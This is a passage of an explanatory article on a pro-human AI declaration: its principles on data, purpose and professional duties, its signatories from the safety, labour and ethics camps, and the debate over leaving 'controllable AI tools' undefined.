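| Data | People can see, correct and delete their personal data, including in training sets. Companies may not exploit data about users' mental or emotional states. | Whether companies must ask first, pay, or document their datasets |
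| Purpose | Developers should solve real problems. AI may not exploit children or cause addiction. | Whether a system needs a defined task or known users |

The most detailed principles concern autonomy, and several closely match Aguirre's own rules. Others reflect ethicists' concerns. For example, the principle that AI must not curtail freedom of association would probably stop police from using face recognition to follow everyone who attended a protest.

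But the principles do not require a defined scope. One of them requires companies to test chatbots before release to find out whether they increase suicidal thoughts or worsen mental illness, which implies that companies will keep selling chatbots. A general coding agent could also satisfy the principles if people could shut it down and it passed any required review.

Aguirre's loyal assistants appear in a narrower form. AI that works in fields such as medicine, law, finance and therapy must take on the duties of those professions, including disclosing conflicts of interest. The royalties he proposes are missing, and the closest principle calls only for sharing AI's benefits broadly. The right to delete data belongs to individuals, so a Māori speaker could ask OpenAI to remove a recording of her voice, but the principle gives Te Hiku's five tribes no say over the other recordings of their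 language.

### Who signed the declaration

The declaration's website lists many signatories from the safety side, including Aguirre, Bengio and Tallinn, as well as David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who worked on the paper with Chan. Labour organisations signed too, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

Meredith Whittaker's signature most clearly crosses the divide between the two sides. She runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and was chief adviser to the AI Now Institute when other experts warned in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. According to the institute, she mocked their statement as technology leaders overpromising their product. The declaration may have been easier for her to sign because its principles don't mention extinction and many of them would limit the power of companies. Globaia, which published the digest of Gebru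 and Torres's paper, also signed.

The declaration's signatories don't include Gebru, Torres, Bender, Mitchell, DAIR or AI Now. They may have declined, or they may not have been asked. Either way, the declaration isn't evidence that the people who most want well-scoped systems have accepted "controllable AI tools" as a description of what they want.

### Does it matter that nobody defined "tool"?

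There is a good case for leaving the word "tool" vague. Residents who oppose a motorway can campaign together without agreeing on what to build instead, and if they had to agree first, the motorway might be finished before they did. Similarly, a teachers' union and an evangelical pastor can both oppose superintelligence while disagreeing about chatbots in schools. Legislators could ban superintelligence without using the word "tool", though they would still have to choose between "most" and "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

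Some supporters have openly acknowledged that parts of what they signed are unsettled. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, added a note to its signature saying that provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they can become policy. It evidently agreed to a general direction and left the details for later.

The case against vagueness is that people may think they have agreed on more than they have, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call an "illusion of consensus". Members of the public are more likely to make this mistake than organisations with lawyers. On its petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, the campaign group Ekō promises "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and hopes to collect a million names. The pledge lists only the declaration's five headings, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". One person could sign because they believe the campaign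 would get rid of chatbots, while another could sign because they use one every day.

The disagreement would return if a legislature exempted "AI tools" from licensing. An AI company would want the exemption to cover its coding agent. Aguirre would ask whether the agent was general, highly autonomous and highly capable all at once, while Mitchell would ask whether it could write and run code outside limits that people had set. Gebru would ask what the agent was for and whose work had gone into its training. The company might satisfy Mitchell by confining the agent, and Aguirre by having a programmer make the important decisions, without answering Gebru's questions.
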